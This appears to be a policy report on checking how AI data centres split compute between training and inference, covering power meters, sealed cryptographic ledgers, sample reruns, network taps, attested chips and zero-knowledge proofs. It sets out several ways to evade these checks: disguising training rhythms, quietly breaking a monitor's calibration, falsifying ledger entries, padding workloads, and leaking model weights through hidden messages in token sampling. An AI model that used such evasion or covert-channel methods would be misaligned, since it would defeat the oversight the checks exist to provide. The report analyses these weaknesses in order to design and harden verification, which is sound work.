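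The detector searches for steps that last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. It would miss a job with 20-second steps unless shorter cycles within each step were also visible. The verifier can extend the search to slower rhythms by using longer frames, but nobody has shown how well that would work. This is a serious gap if the largest jobs have the longest steps.

Other regular loads can also look like training. Kimpson and colleagues tested three related detectors on a stream of user requests that arrived at fixed intervals and on a power controller that switched up and down. The detectors labelled both as training in at least 97% of cases. Large batch inference jobs may have a similar cycle because they repeat the same computation on each batch. An alarm therefore shows that the building's power use follows a regular cycle, but the verifier still has to find the cause.

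The simulated operator also tried eight ways of hiding its training. Only one hid a large share of the five-minute windows, up to 73% in its strongest form. In a small experiment with a real model, that form needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, though how much more it would need at the scale of a leading model is unknown.

### Why one alarm is not enough

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a day has 288 five-minute windows:

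288 × 0.01 = 2.88 false alarms a day

A building that never ran a large training job would set off more than 1,000 false alarms a year. The chance of a day without one would be 0.99^288, or about 5.5%. If inspectors visited after every alarm, they would spend nearly all their time with operators who had done nothing wrong.

Counting the alarms over a whole day solves much of the problem. If false alarms occur independently, fewer than one day in 1,000 would have ten or more. An undisguised training run that the software detects in 96% of windows would cause about 276 alarms a day. The verifier could therefore ignore days with fewer than ten alarms and still catch such a run easily.

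The drawback of daily counting is that the verifier has to wait until the day is over. Kimpson and colleagues instead keep a running score, which starts at 1. For each window, they work out what share of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training job look at least as much like training, and then update the score:

new score = old score × 1 ÷ (2 × √share)

A window in the top 1% multiplies the score by five, one in the top quarter leaves it unchanged, and the least suspicious window halves it. Without training, the multiplier averages one, so a high score is unlikely to build up by chance. The verifier raises an alarm when the score passes 1,000. Five consecutive windows in the top 1%, which would take 25 minutes, would be enough, since 5^5 is 3,125.

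In 2,000 simulated days without a large training job, this rule raised three false alarms, or 0.15%. Against the most effective disguise, it caught 44% of training runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would not necessarily catch the rest, because in some of those runs the software flagged at most 2% of the windows, or about six a day, which is hard to distinguish from the usual three.

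This arithmetic assumes that one false alarm doesn't make the next more likely. But a single faulty cooling controller might produce the same rhythm for weeks and cause hundreds of alarms. The verifier should therefore record the building's ordinary rhythms when it knows that no large training job is running, and set the thresholds from those recordings.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

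A verifier can also record the power signature of each kind of work the operator has declared, and later look for anything that doesn't match. This way it doesn't have to define what training looks like. Kimpson (2026) tested this check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 GPU. The declared activities were processing prompts, generating answers and standing idle, all with one small model of 168 million parameters.

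The software learned only from recordings of declared work, with no examples of training. It checked the current in five-second windows, each starting one second after the last, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 periods of training among declared inference, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds. For 47, an alarm was already on when the training began, and Kimpson counted these as caught because the alarm was off most of the time between training periods. In separate tests, the software flagged at least 99.9% of windows from each of five kinds of disguised training.

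The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but the period is so short that the true false-alarm rate while the chip serves users could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each chip.

The check depends on two sets of reference recordings. The software uses the first to learn what declared work looks like. It uses the second to set how unusual a reading must be to count as suspicious, with a threshold that only 5% of the windows in that set exceed.

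If the inspectors forget to record an idle chip for either set, the monitor flags idleness as undeclared work. In Kimpson's test, its alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. That makes the monitor useless, but the inspectors can at least see that something is wrong.

The more dangerous mistake is to leave idleness out of the first set and include it in the second. The software then rates an idle chip as very unusual, but because the second set defines acceptable readings, the threshold rises far enough to accept both idle chips and hidden training. In Kimpson's test, this monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so its lack of alarms looked the same as a working monitor's.

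If an operator ran training while the verifier was recording the reference, that could have the same effect. Inspectors therefore need to control what the chip runs during those recordings. They should also test the monitor with work they know is training. The working monitor flagged all such work, and the one that had failed silently flagged 0.17% of it. But ordinary training is a fairly easy test, and Kimpson found that a damaged monitor could pass it while missing training that ran alongside inference. The test jobs should therefore include some that are harder to recognise.

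Signatures can also change from day to day. With a short reference from a single session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the answer generation recorded on other days, so the verifier should record over several sessions. The verifier also needs a recording of every kind of declared work. That may be practical for a site that serves a few models, but not for a cloud provider whose customers run thousands of different programs. Any customer who started an unrecorded physics simulation would set off the alarm, because the check flags every kind of undeclared work. In Kimpson's test, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during non-AI work.

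The usual alternative, a classifier that learns from examples of training, also has problems. On the new recordings, Kimpson tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled every window of prompt processing as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4% of windows but missed one of the hidden training runs. These errors occurred even though both sets of recordings came from the same model of chip, so an accuracy figure from one laboratory is not enough to choose a method for a whole industry.

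Monitoring every chip this closely would also produce a lot of data. At Kimpson's rate of about 200,000 two-byte readings a second, the total would be about 35 gigabytes a day for one chip and about 345 terabytes a day for 10,000 chips. The verifier could process the readings on site and keep only the results, or fit probes to a random sample of chips.

### What a meter can confirm in a report

Power readings are a good way to detect large amounts of idle time. In the example of the operator with 10,000 chips, each chip draws 560 watts when busy and 100 otherwise. If the chips were busy 80% of the time, as the operator reported, they would draw 4.68 megawatts on average, compared with 2.84 megawatts if they were busy only 40% of the time. The difference would be visible even if the estimate were off by 10%. High power draw is much weaker evidence of useful work, because a chip can draw hundreds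 of watts without doing anything useful, as it does when running Meta's dummy arithmetic.

Meters can also support a claim about the main type of work in a building, if the building's power isn't smoothed and the training has a rhythm in the range that the detector searches. They suit a simple promise, such as to use one building only for live inference and not for any large training. Like the telemetry classifier, they would help little with a promise to pause only pre-training, because reinforcement learning can also produce a training rhythm.

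A power reading alone cannot establish exact workload shares. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy an A100 uses for each arithmetic operation. At 16-bit precision, it used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. Even if a meter showed exactly how much energy went into arithmetic, the number of operations could therefore differ by a factor of two. This uncertainty also rules out calculating MFU from power, since MFU requires a count of operations.

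They then calculated the maximum amount of hidden computation that an energy reading could miss. In the worst case, it was between 0.41 and 1.16 times what the chip could do at its declared precision. The upper figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster number format. The maximum fell to 0.059 when they assumed that the verifier could repeat the declared work on its own chips, knew the clock speed and could narrow down what the hidden work might be. Outsiders do not yet have a reliable way to read the clock speed.

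These results are for one chip, and there is no equivalent calculation yet for a whole building. If the lower figure of 0.41 applied to the 10,000-chip operator, it would correspond to about 2.95 million chip-hours a month, more than the operator's entire pre-training line.

A meter can't identify tenants either. A training rhythm in the power supply to Colossus 2 could come from SpaceX's own model or from a model that one of its customers is training. Separate meters would help if each tenant had its own switchboards, but not if their jobs shared racks. Even separate meters wouldn't show whether a developer's customers or its own staff were using the power.

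### What a real building would add

Measurements from real buildings are scarce. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of H100s ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, but used a model to scale the results up to a whole facility. Meta's measurements cover a real site, but one company runs it and the published work concentrates on pre-training. Kimpson and colleagues plan a test with many GPUs and an external meter, but say they don't yet have the equipment.

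A useful test would place meters on a sample of chips and racks, on the switchboards and on the building's supply at the same time. The researchers would compare the readings with the tenants' job logs. They could then measure how much of the training rhythm each stage removes, and repeat the comparison with power smoothing on and off. Rules would limit who sees the readings and logs, since both reveal something about how the operator schedules its work.

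Several tenants would make the test much harder than the simulations. In one simulation, the software detected training in every window even though the main training run had only 20% of the AI workload's peak power. But smaller training and fine-tuning jobs used the other 80%, and they had rhythms of their own. Testing a building where customers' chatbots used that 80% would show whether the software could find one training job among many unrelated services. Testing with two large training jobs at once would show whether it could tell them apart.

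The test would also measure the false-alarm rate on real equipment. A month has 8,640 five-minute windows, so at a rate of 1% the researchers would expect about 86 false alarms if no large training job ran. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth, provided the alarms are independent. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one false alarm in 1,000 days, the verifier would need about 3,000 training-free days without a false alarm, which means monitoring 100 such buildings for a month.

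## Proving totals from sealed records

A power meter can expose a large discrepancy, but exact workload shares have to come from the operator's own records, which also reveal how its scheduler works. Cryptography lets the operator seal these records every hour, so that it can't change them later, and then prove facts about them without disclosing them. Showing that the records were true when the operator sealed them is much harder.

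### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, typically 32 bytes. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same value. If an operator sends a regulator the hash of Monday's job log on Monday night, it can't pass off an edited log as the original on Friday, because the hashes wouldn't match.

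A plain hash does not hide a small number well. If the operator hashed the number of chips that were training in one hour, the regulator could hash every number from 0 to 10,000 and see which one matched. The operator therefore hashes the figure together with a long, secret random number. The result is called a commitment. The operator cannot later change the figure, and nobody else can work it out until the operator discloses it along with the random number.

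One value can also seal many records. In a structure called a Merkle tree, software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. For a month with 50,000 jobs, the operator sends the regulator only that value. If an auditor later asks for one job, the operator supplies its record and 16 hashes, from which the auditor can recalculate the value without seeing the other 49,999 records.

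### Sealing 720 hourly ledgers

A 30-day month has 720 hours. The operator with 10,000 chips fills in a ledger for each hour, with one entry for each of the seven categories. It records chip-seconds so that every entry is a whole number. The entries for one hour add up to 36 million.

It seals each entry with a kind of commitment that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen introduced in 1991:

commitment = g^entry × h^secret

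Here g and h are fixed public numbers, and the secret is a new random number for each entry. The software divides the result by a very large prime number and keeps only the remainder, which makes the entry impossible to recover.

Multiplying two of these commitments adds the entries inside them, because exponents add. Suppose the operator commits to 12 million chip-seconds of pre-training with the secret 17, and to 15 million in the next hour with the secret 42. The product is a commitment to 27 million with the secret 59. (Real secrets have more than 70 digits.)

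The month then goes as follows:

1. At the end of each hour, the operator sends the verifier seven commitments, which makes 5,040 over the month.
2. At the end of the month, it reports the total for each category and the sum of that category's 720 secrets.
3. The verifier multiplies each category's 720 commitments and checks that the product equals g^total × h^(sum of secrets).
4. For each hour, the operator also discloses the sum of the seven secrets. The verifier checks that the hour's seven commitments multiply to a commitment to 36 million.

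The verifier now knows that the sealed pre-training entries add up to 8.64 billion chip-seconds, or 2.40 million chip-hours, and that the records account for all 10,000 chips in every hour. It doesn't know how many chips were training in any particular hour.

The operator can seal each job's chip-seconds in the same way, so that the job entries for each hour multiply to give that hour's commitment. An auditor who opens a sampled job can then be sure that its chip-seconds are part of the reported total. If the operator later finds a mistake, it seals a replacement for the whole hour. The verifier keeps the original and can see that the hour's record changed, but not how.

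An operator that knew which power of g produces h could open a commitment to any figure it liked. The usual remedy is to calculate h from the hash of a public text, so that neither side can choose it.

### Why no entry may be negative

Suppose the operator wants to pass off 1 million chip-hours of pre-training as live inference. It seals true figures for 719 of the month's 720 hours. In the remaining hour, it subtracts 1 million chip-hours from pre-training, which makes that entry negative, and adds 1 million to live inference. That hour's entries still add up to 10,000 chip-hours, and the false monthly totals match the commitments. An auditor who opened ten hours at random would miss the false one 98.6% of the time.

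If entries can't be negative, the operator can remove no more from each hour than the pre-training done in it, which averages 3,333 chip-hours. If the pre-training was spread evenly over the month, the same deception would need false entries in about 300 hours. Ten random checks would miss all of them only about 0.4% of the time.

The operator can prove that an entry isn't negative without disclosing it. It writes the entry in binary, which takes at most 26 digits, commits to each digit separately, and proves that each is 0 or 1 without showing which. The verifier combines the digit commitments, weighting each by its power of two, and checks that the result matches the commitment to the entry. A match shows that the entry is a sum of non-negative terms, so it can't be negative.

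This is a small zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Covering the month takes 131,040 digit proofs, which an ordinary computer should be able to check in minutes.

### Correct sums of false entries

These proofs cannot show whether the operator's original records were true. An operator that labelled half its pre-training jobs as live inference from the start could seal the false entries, prove that none was negative and report totals that matched them.

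Sealing lets an auditor sample records after the operator has committed to them and can no longer change them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this approach to fine-tuning and inference, and notes that auditors of outsourced computing have long relied on it. But opening a record shows only what the operator entered, so the verifier still needs a way to compare the entry with what the chips did.

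### Rerunning a random sample

The most direct way to make the comparison is to redo some of the work. Baker and colleagues describe a verifier who checks a training job by picking two neighbouring checkpoints at random, loading the earlier one with the declared code and data, and confirming that training produces the later one. For inference, the verifier reruns a sample of prompts and compares the answers.

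A rerun can differ slightly from the original even when the operator is honest, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that exact reruns are possible if the operator logs the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how it split the model across chips and the size of each batch. Only the batch size changes while a service is running, so the extra logging is modest. A mismatch could still come from a hardware fault, so the two sides have to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

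Baker and colleagues describe other ways a dishonest operator could cheat, such as "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data, or records stitched together from different runs. Choosing the starting weights and the order of the data at random defeats many of these tricks. It works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can shuffle it beforehand.

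The greater danger for a workload ledger is that the operator exaggerates how much computing a genuine job needed. The operator could declare the same job twice, pad the code with calculations it never ran, or declare work whose answers it could predict with little computing. It could then use the hours it saved for something else. A verifier can search for duplicates and ask for intermediate results as well as answers, but Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be the hardest of these methods to catch.

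The sample contains model weights and customers' data, so the rerun has to take place where the verifier can't copy them and the operator can't fake the result. Cankaya proposes building a sealed facility inside the operator's data centre, possibly as small as three server racks, connected to outside networks only through closely controlled links. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply computers, which all receive the same inputs. No result leaves until the outputs agree, and if nothing is wrong, the facility releases little more than a list of the records it checked.

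Fast AI chips are too complex for anyone to vouch for fully, so each party uses a small, simple computer to control them. That computer sends the chips the inputs but not the answer the operator claimed. Tampered chips therefore couldn't repeat the claimed answer and would have to do the calculation.

### Tapping the network

A rerun can test only the work that the operator recorded, but network taps provide a record that the operator doesn't write. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for every data link between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the content passing through it and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the content and must produce any part the verifier later asks for.

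Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, little more than fused glass fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends, so it can confirm that only hashes leave. The device also overwrites unused fields in each packet and evens out the timing, because an operator could hide messages in either. Both sides supply the random numbers for this, and each commits to its own before seeing the other's.

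With such a record, an operator that reported 2.16 million chip-hours of live inference would need to show requests and answers on a matching scale. The taps are meant to stop the operator from getting a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed. They wouldn't directly reveal the training run itself, because the chips exchange training results inside the building.

That protection still has a gap, because language models pick their words partly at random. An operator could use those choices to send a hidden message at about 0.1 bits per token, even if the verifier reran the work. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden message could carry 40 megabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Exact reruns would close most of the gap.

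Taps between servers could record training directly, but a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues therefore expect taps to keep only a random sample. No one yet knows how to work out from the sample which program the chips ran.

### Attested code in protected hardware

Some chips can create a protected area that even the machine's owner can't look into. The chip starts only approved software there and signs an attestation, a statement of which code it ran. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could sign a certificate for every job, stating the code, the data and the chip-hours. An operator that deleted a certificate would leave a gap in its total.

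An approved program could also read the scheduler's records inside the protected area, compute the ledger and sign only the seven monthly totals. The verifier would then know that the right program had calculated the totals, but not whether the scheduler's labels were true. Certificates that describe the job's code avoid this weakness, but the software that writes them must recognise model weights and training data even when an operator has disguised them.

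Several chip makers already sell the basic features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot of confidential model evaluations. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes the current tools as a patchwork. Aarne wants to extend them to a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras and access controls, and notes that governments can't mandate a system that has no precise standards. Ansari, citing an earlier assessment, adds that GPU protection did not yet cover jobs spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

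Security is the larger worry. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. A national regulator might reasonably accept Nvidia's signature on a company's report, but rival governments probably wouldn't, since each might suspect the other of influencing the manufacturer.

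### Zero-knowledge proofs of whole workloads

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed facility by letting the operator prove that a sealed model produced a sealed answer without revealing either. But proving the billions of operations in a language model takes far longer than proving that a ledger entry isn't negative, which takes a fraction of a second.

Cankaya uses the results of zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Running that pass takes less than half a second at 40% of the chip's peak speed, so proving it takes roughly 2,000 times as long as running it. If a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day, proving every request would take about 160 million GPUs.

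Sampling keeps the computation manageable. With 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the fleet, the operator could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false. But this covers only requests the operator recorded, so it wouldn't reveal a hidden training run. Kimpson and colleagues also cite work in which a "hollow" model passed such proofs with little computation, so a valid proof is weak evidence of how many chip-hours the work took.

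Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that existing systems have proved single fine-tuning steps and check a simplified version of the arithmetic that chips perform. In the paper's own design, the developer commits to the data, the architecture and the starting weights before training begins. During the run, the developer hashes intermediate results at every step while taps record the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer reruns each one from stored weights and proves that the results match the hashes.

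The design covers only pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several sites and mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token and include several of the largest open models. At best, it could confirm the third of installed hours that the 10,000-chip ledger lists as pre-training.

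These approaches differ widely in cost and readiness:

| Method | Stage of development | Cost | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a sample | Working draft of a full system, with some parts tested | Cankaya's target for the whole system is under 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% | The sealed facility doesn't leak, and the checks catch faked records |
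| Network taps | Design and a slow software simulation | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration device | Guards and sensors cover every other way out of the building |
| Attested code | Basic features on sale, no complete reporting system | About $120 billion to replace 4 million H100s if their protection proved faulty | The chip's designer, manufacturer and supply chain |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Demonstrated on models with 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes on one A100 for each proof | The mathematics, and that the records are complete |
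| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | About three years from a proof of concept | An estimated 2% to 10% on top of training, before the cost of the proofs | The mathematics and the network taps |

### Leaving too few chip-hours for a large job

A verifier doesn't have to confirm every chip-hour. In what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, it confirms enough of them that the remainder couldn't support a large undeclared job:

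largest hidden job = unverified chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × highest plausible MFU

Suppose the verifier has confirmed 6.48 million of the operator's 7.20 million chip-hours for the month, which leaves 0.72 million unverified. If the chips are H100s and a hidden job could reach 50% MFU, it could perform at most 1.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, or 13% of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The verifier can therefore rule out a run of that size within the month. But a hidden job can continue from one month to the next, and with the same gap every month it could pass the threshold in the eighth.

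On a larger fleet, the verifier can leave only a much smaller share of hours unconfirmed. With a million H100s, it would have to confirm all but 0.77% of the month's hours to rule out the same run.

The difficult step is deciding how many chip-hours a declared job accounts for. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues propose starts from the number of operations, which the verifier checks by rerunning samples:

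chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU)

The verifier has to assume a high MFU. If it assumed 40% and the operator had secretly reached 50%, the operator could finish the declared work in 80% of the time and use the rest for something else. But a high assumption penalises honest operators. If pre-training took 2.40 million hours at 40% MFU, a verifier assuming 50% would accept only 1.92 million of them. The other 0.48 million would make up two thirds of the 0.72 million unverified hours, even though the operator had hidden nothing. Under the same assumption, a run like Reflection's, at 21%, would leave 58% of its hours unexplained.

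The discrepancy would be larger for live inference, which typically runs at an MFU of 8%. Assuming 50% would account for only 0.35 million of its 2.16 million hours. The verifier therefore needs a separate estimate of achievable MFU for each kind of work and chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could also help honest operators reach the assumed figure. Their alternatives are to estimate operations from power readings, which involves large uncertainty, or to count the hours in which a chip's power and traffic match the pattern of a job the verifier has already confirmed.

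*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers a way round the problem for inference. The operator divides its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside it. The slow links are fast enough for text but too slow for the results that chips have to exchange in a large training run. The verifier can then count the group's hours as free of large-scale training without knowing its MFU or its schedule. The drawbacks are that the links may be too slow for images and video, and that new training methods might need less traffic.

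Hours in reserve need another check. Cankaya describes filling a machine's memory with random data, which leaves no room for a model, and then asking for parts of the data at unpredictable times. Clearing and filling the fast memory of a group of chips takes tens of minutes, so the technique would suit chips that the operator expects to leave idle for days. It is still at an early stage.

### Whether totals are enough

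Cankaya expects even a correct training total, or a correct split between training and inference, to be "not sufficient against covert AI development or deployment". The system is designed for an agreement between rival states and assumes that each government and its companies would work together to cheat. Cankaya's proposed rules would require developers to keep models' reasoning readable, get each model approved before use, and block certain uses. Two clusters could each spend 54% of their hours on training while only one broke all of these rules. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each pass through a model, but asks readers of the draft whether this is too ambitious.

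Chip-hour figures support the objection. A round of preference tuning like Tülu 405B's takes roughly 350 chip-hours on H100s at 40% MFU, so about 2,000 such rounds would fit into the 0.72 million unverified chip-hours. A verifier that relied on compute accounting could rule out the training of a large new model and still miss a substantial change to an existing one.

Other researchers would start with totals because regulators could collect them soon. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report each customer's total operations to the American export-control authority twice a year, and that auditors check the figures against allocation logs, bills and usage data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats simple measurements of chips as a second check on the operator's records. These measurements require little access, but an operator might be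 able to disguise training as inference by running the training 20% slower.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different rules. Energy planners and investors need only totals, which don't require identifying individual passes through a model. A competition authority needs totals by tenant, plus sealed job records that it can open if a customer complains. Compute accounting is a good fit for a training threshold, since a violation by definition involves a large amount of compute.

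If an operator promised to pause pre-training, a truthful ledger would clearly show the drop in pre-training chip-hours. But the operator could continue the work and relabel it as post-training. To detect this, the verifier would have to rerun samples from the remaining training jobs and check what they were training the model to do.

Lists of approved models, bans on particular uses and limits on AI research need the stronger standard. Inference takes relatively few chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that checks on how chips are used would give high confidence that such limits were being followed only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters. Amodei's proposed waiting period, during which a developer couldn't use a new model to improve its successors, is a rule of this kind. Within one country, a regulator might accept sealed records of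 which model served which staff account and open a random sample of them. It could do so because it can question employees and fine a company that lies, powers that two rival governments would not have over each other.

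## Protecting scheduling methods in a report

An operator that seals its records must still open some of them to auditors, and the regulator that receives its proven totals may publish them. Operators object that rivals could exploit this information. A rival would need detailed records to learn a scheduling method, but a monthly total may be enough to work out how much one customer buys or when a training run began.

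### What an operator has to lose

| Information | What someone else could do with it | How long it stays valuable | Where it first shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rules | Copy them, or exploit them to get chips sooner | Until the operator changes the rules | Hourly totals |
| Demand forecasts | Predict when the operator will run short | Weeks, or longer for daily and weekly cycles | Hourly totals, in part |
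| Placement methods | Fit more work onto the same chips | Years | Job records that name the server |
| Customer volumes | Approach the largest customers with a better offer | Months | Monthly totals by tenant |
| Timing of training runs | Plan a competing release | Until the model comes out | Monthly totals by category |

An operator's own teams, as well as other companies, could exploit the details of its scheduling method. If those teams knew exactly how the scheduler chose between waiting jobs, they could split or relabel their work to move up the queue, and everyone else would wait longer.

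Monthly totals first expose customer volumes and training dates, which are not part of the scheduler. An operator that says it opposes monthly totals to protect its scheduling method is probably worried about something else, which may also deserve protection.

### Anthropic's orchestration layer

Anthropic made both kinds of claim when it filed to sell shares. As Forlini reports, its S-1 describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that matches workloads to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several clouds and took "years of significant investment to build". Anthropic also warns in the filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "gain insight" into its business and compute needs. All three supply it with computing, compete with it, own part of it and buy its models.

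The first claim is about a method, which a ledger of chip-hours would not disclose. The ledger would show how many chip-hours Anthropic used for live inference, but not why its software sent a given job to a TPU instead of a GPU.

The second claim, about quantities, is harder to dismiss. Each supplier already sees the computing it rents to a developer, and Heim and colleagues think it could tell large-scale training from inference. But it can't see what the developer rents elsewhere. Suppose a developer uses 3 million chip-hours a month on Amazon's cloud and publishes a total of 8 million. Amazon could subtract its own share and learn that 5 million went to its competitors. After a few months it would know whether it was losing the developer's business. Publishing percentages without the total would prevent this subtraction.

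The warning appears among the S-1's risk factors, where companies have a legal incentive to list anything that might go wrong. It is good evidence that Anthropic worries about its suppliers, but does little to show that any of them has used such information against the company.

Anthropic also publishes some allocation figures. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the S-1 breaks down the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving Claude's customers. Outsiders also make estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating how much computing five large developers, including Anthropic, use for research and for inference.

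In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measurements that AI developers should publish. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic gave a sample of its own figures for 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took another 12% or so.

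Four weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave "compute or training information" as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. The two positions are compatible if the company objects to publishing quantities and dates but not shares. Its July figures covered one week, came out two months later, and gave percentages of research compute without the total. These protections are sensible, but a company that chooses which week to report could choose one that makes it look good.

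### What Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published

Several large operators have gone much further and released cluster traces, which are logs of real jobs for researchers to study. Google's 2011 trace covers 29 days on about 12,500 machines. It lists each task's priority and when the scheduler started, evicted or finished it. Google disguised the data by replacing the names of users and jobs with codes and giving processor and memory sizes as fractions of the largest machine's, as Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein (2012) explain in *Obfuscatory Obscanturism*. Google later released a month of records from eight clusters, which Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Borg: the Next Generation*. Both traces cover ordinary processors and memory, so they reveal little about AI chips.

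*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) studies Microsoft's trace, which does cover GPUs. For each training job, the public version gives the submission time, the start and end of every attempt, and the GPUs involved. It replaces the names of users and teams with codes. Microsoft was more careful with live inference. For two language-model services, it released only each request's arrival time and numbers of input and output tokens, leaving out the customers, the text and the number of GPUs.

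Alibaba released two months of jobs from a cluster of more than 6,000 GPUs, which Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2022) describe in *MLaaS in the Wild*. The company shifted all the dates by the same amount but kept the true hour and day of the week, so researchers could study daily and weekly cycles without knowing the real dates. This protection is fairly weak, because someone who recognised a public holiday or a known outage in the data could work out the shift and recover every date.

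Operators have published their methods too, including Google (Borg), Meta (MAST) and ZTE (Kant). Alibaba's team even released the code for a scheduler that it valued at about $460,000 a month.

These companies released priority rules and eviction records once the data were old and the names disguised, so it is hard to argue that such information is always too sensitive to share. They held back who the customers were, what the jobs were for, how large the machines were, and, in Google's case, how productive its AI fleet is. This evidence is limited because each company chose which cluster and period to release, and none of the traces shows the current fleet of a leading AI developer. The companies also published the traces for researchers, who are a friendlier audience than a competitor with a team of analysts.

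### What each level of detail reveals

For the operator with 10,000 chips, one month's seven category totals would reveal little about the scheduling method, but a series of them can reveal the date of a training run. For example, a rival might know that the operator trains its large models on 5,000 chips, which provide 120,000 chip-hours a day. If the operator reports 2.40 million chip-hours of pre-training one month and 3.60 million the next, the rival can calculate that those chips were training for 20 days in the first month and 30 in the second. The run therefore probably began about ten days into the first month.

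Hourly totals would reveal much more. Here are two hours from one day:

| Category | Chips at 04:00 | Chips at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Post-training | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Live inference | 1,900 | 4,100 |
| Batch inference | 1,700 | 100 |
| Experiments and evaluation | 600 | 200 |
| Available but unallocated | 500 | 300 |
| Unavailable | 500 | 500 |

Live inference needed another 2,200 chips by 11:00. The operator took 1,600 from batch inference, 400 from experiments and 200 from the reserve. If this happened every weekday, an outsider could conclude that the operator takes chips from batch work and experiments before taking any from training. A rival could also see that only 300 chips were free at 11:00, a good time to offer the operator's customers a faster service.

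The hourly totals would still leave the mechanism unclear, because a fixed timetable, a demand forecast and simple evictions could all produce the same figures. A day with an unusual surge in requests would help to tell them apart. The scheduler probably had a forecast if batch work shrank before the surge, and was probably reacting to demand if it shrank only afterwards.

### Inferring the rules from job records

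An outsider with job records could often identify the scheduling rule. For example, a scheduler might interrupt small jobs once a large one has waited too long. Suppose its log contains 40 large jobs that had to wait. Twenty-five started on free chips within an hour, and the scheduler interrupted nothing. For each of the other 15, it interrupted the first small job between 60 and 61 minutes after the large job joined the queue. Simple arithmetic is enough to show that the limit is almost certainly one hour.

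Working out a scheduler's priorities takes more data but no great ingenuity. Each time the scheduler starts one job while another that would have fitted is still waiting, that choice shows which of the two it ranks higher. In *Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2016), Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues trained software to make scheduling choices similar to those of human experts by comparing each task an expert chose with the ones the expert passed over. The same approach should work on an automatic scheduler, which is usually more consistent than a person.

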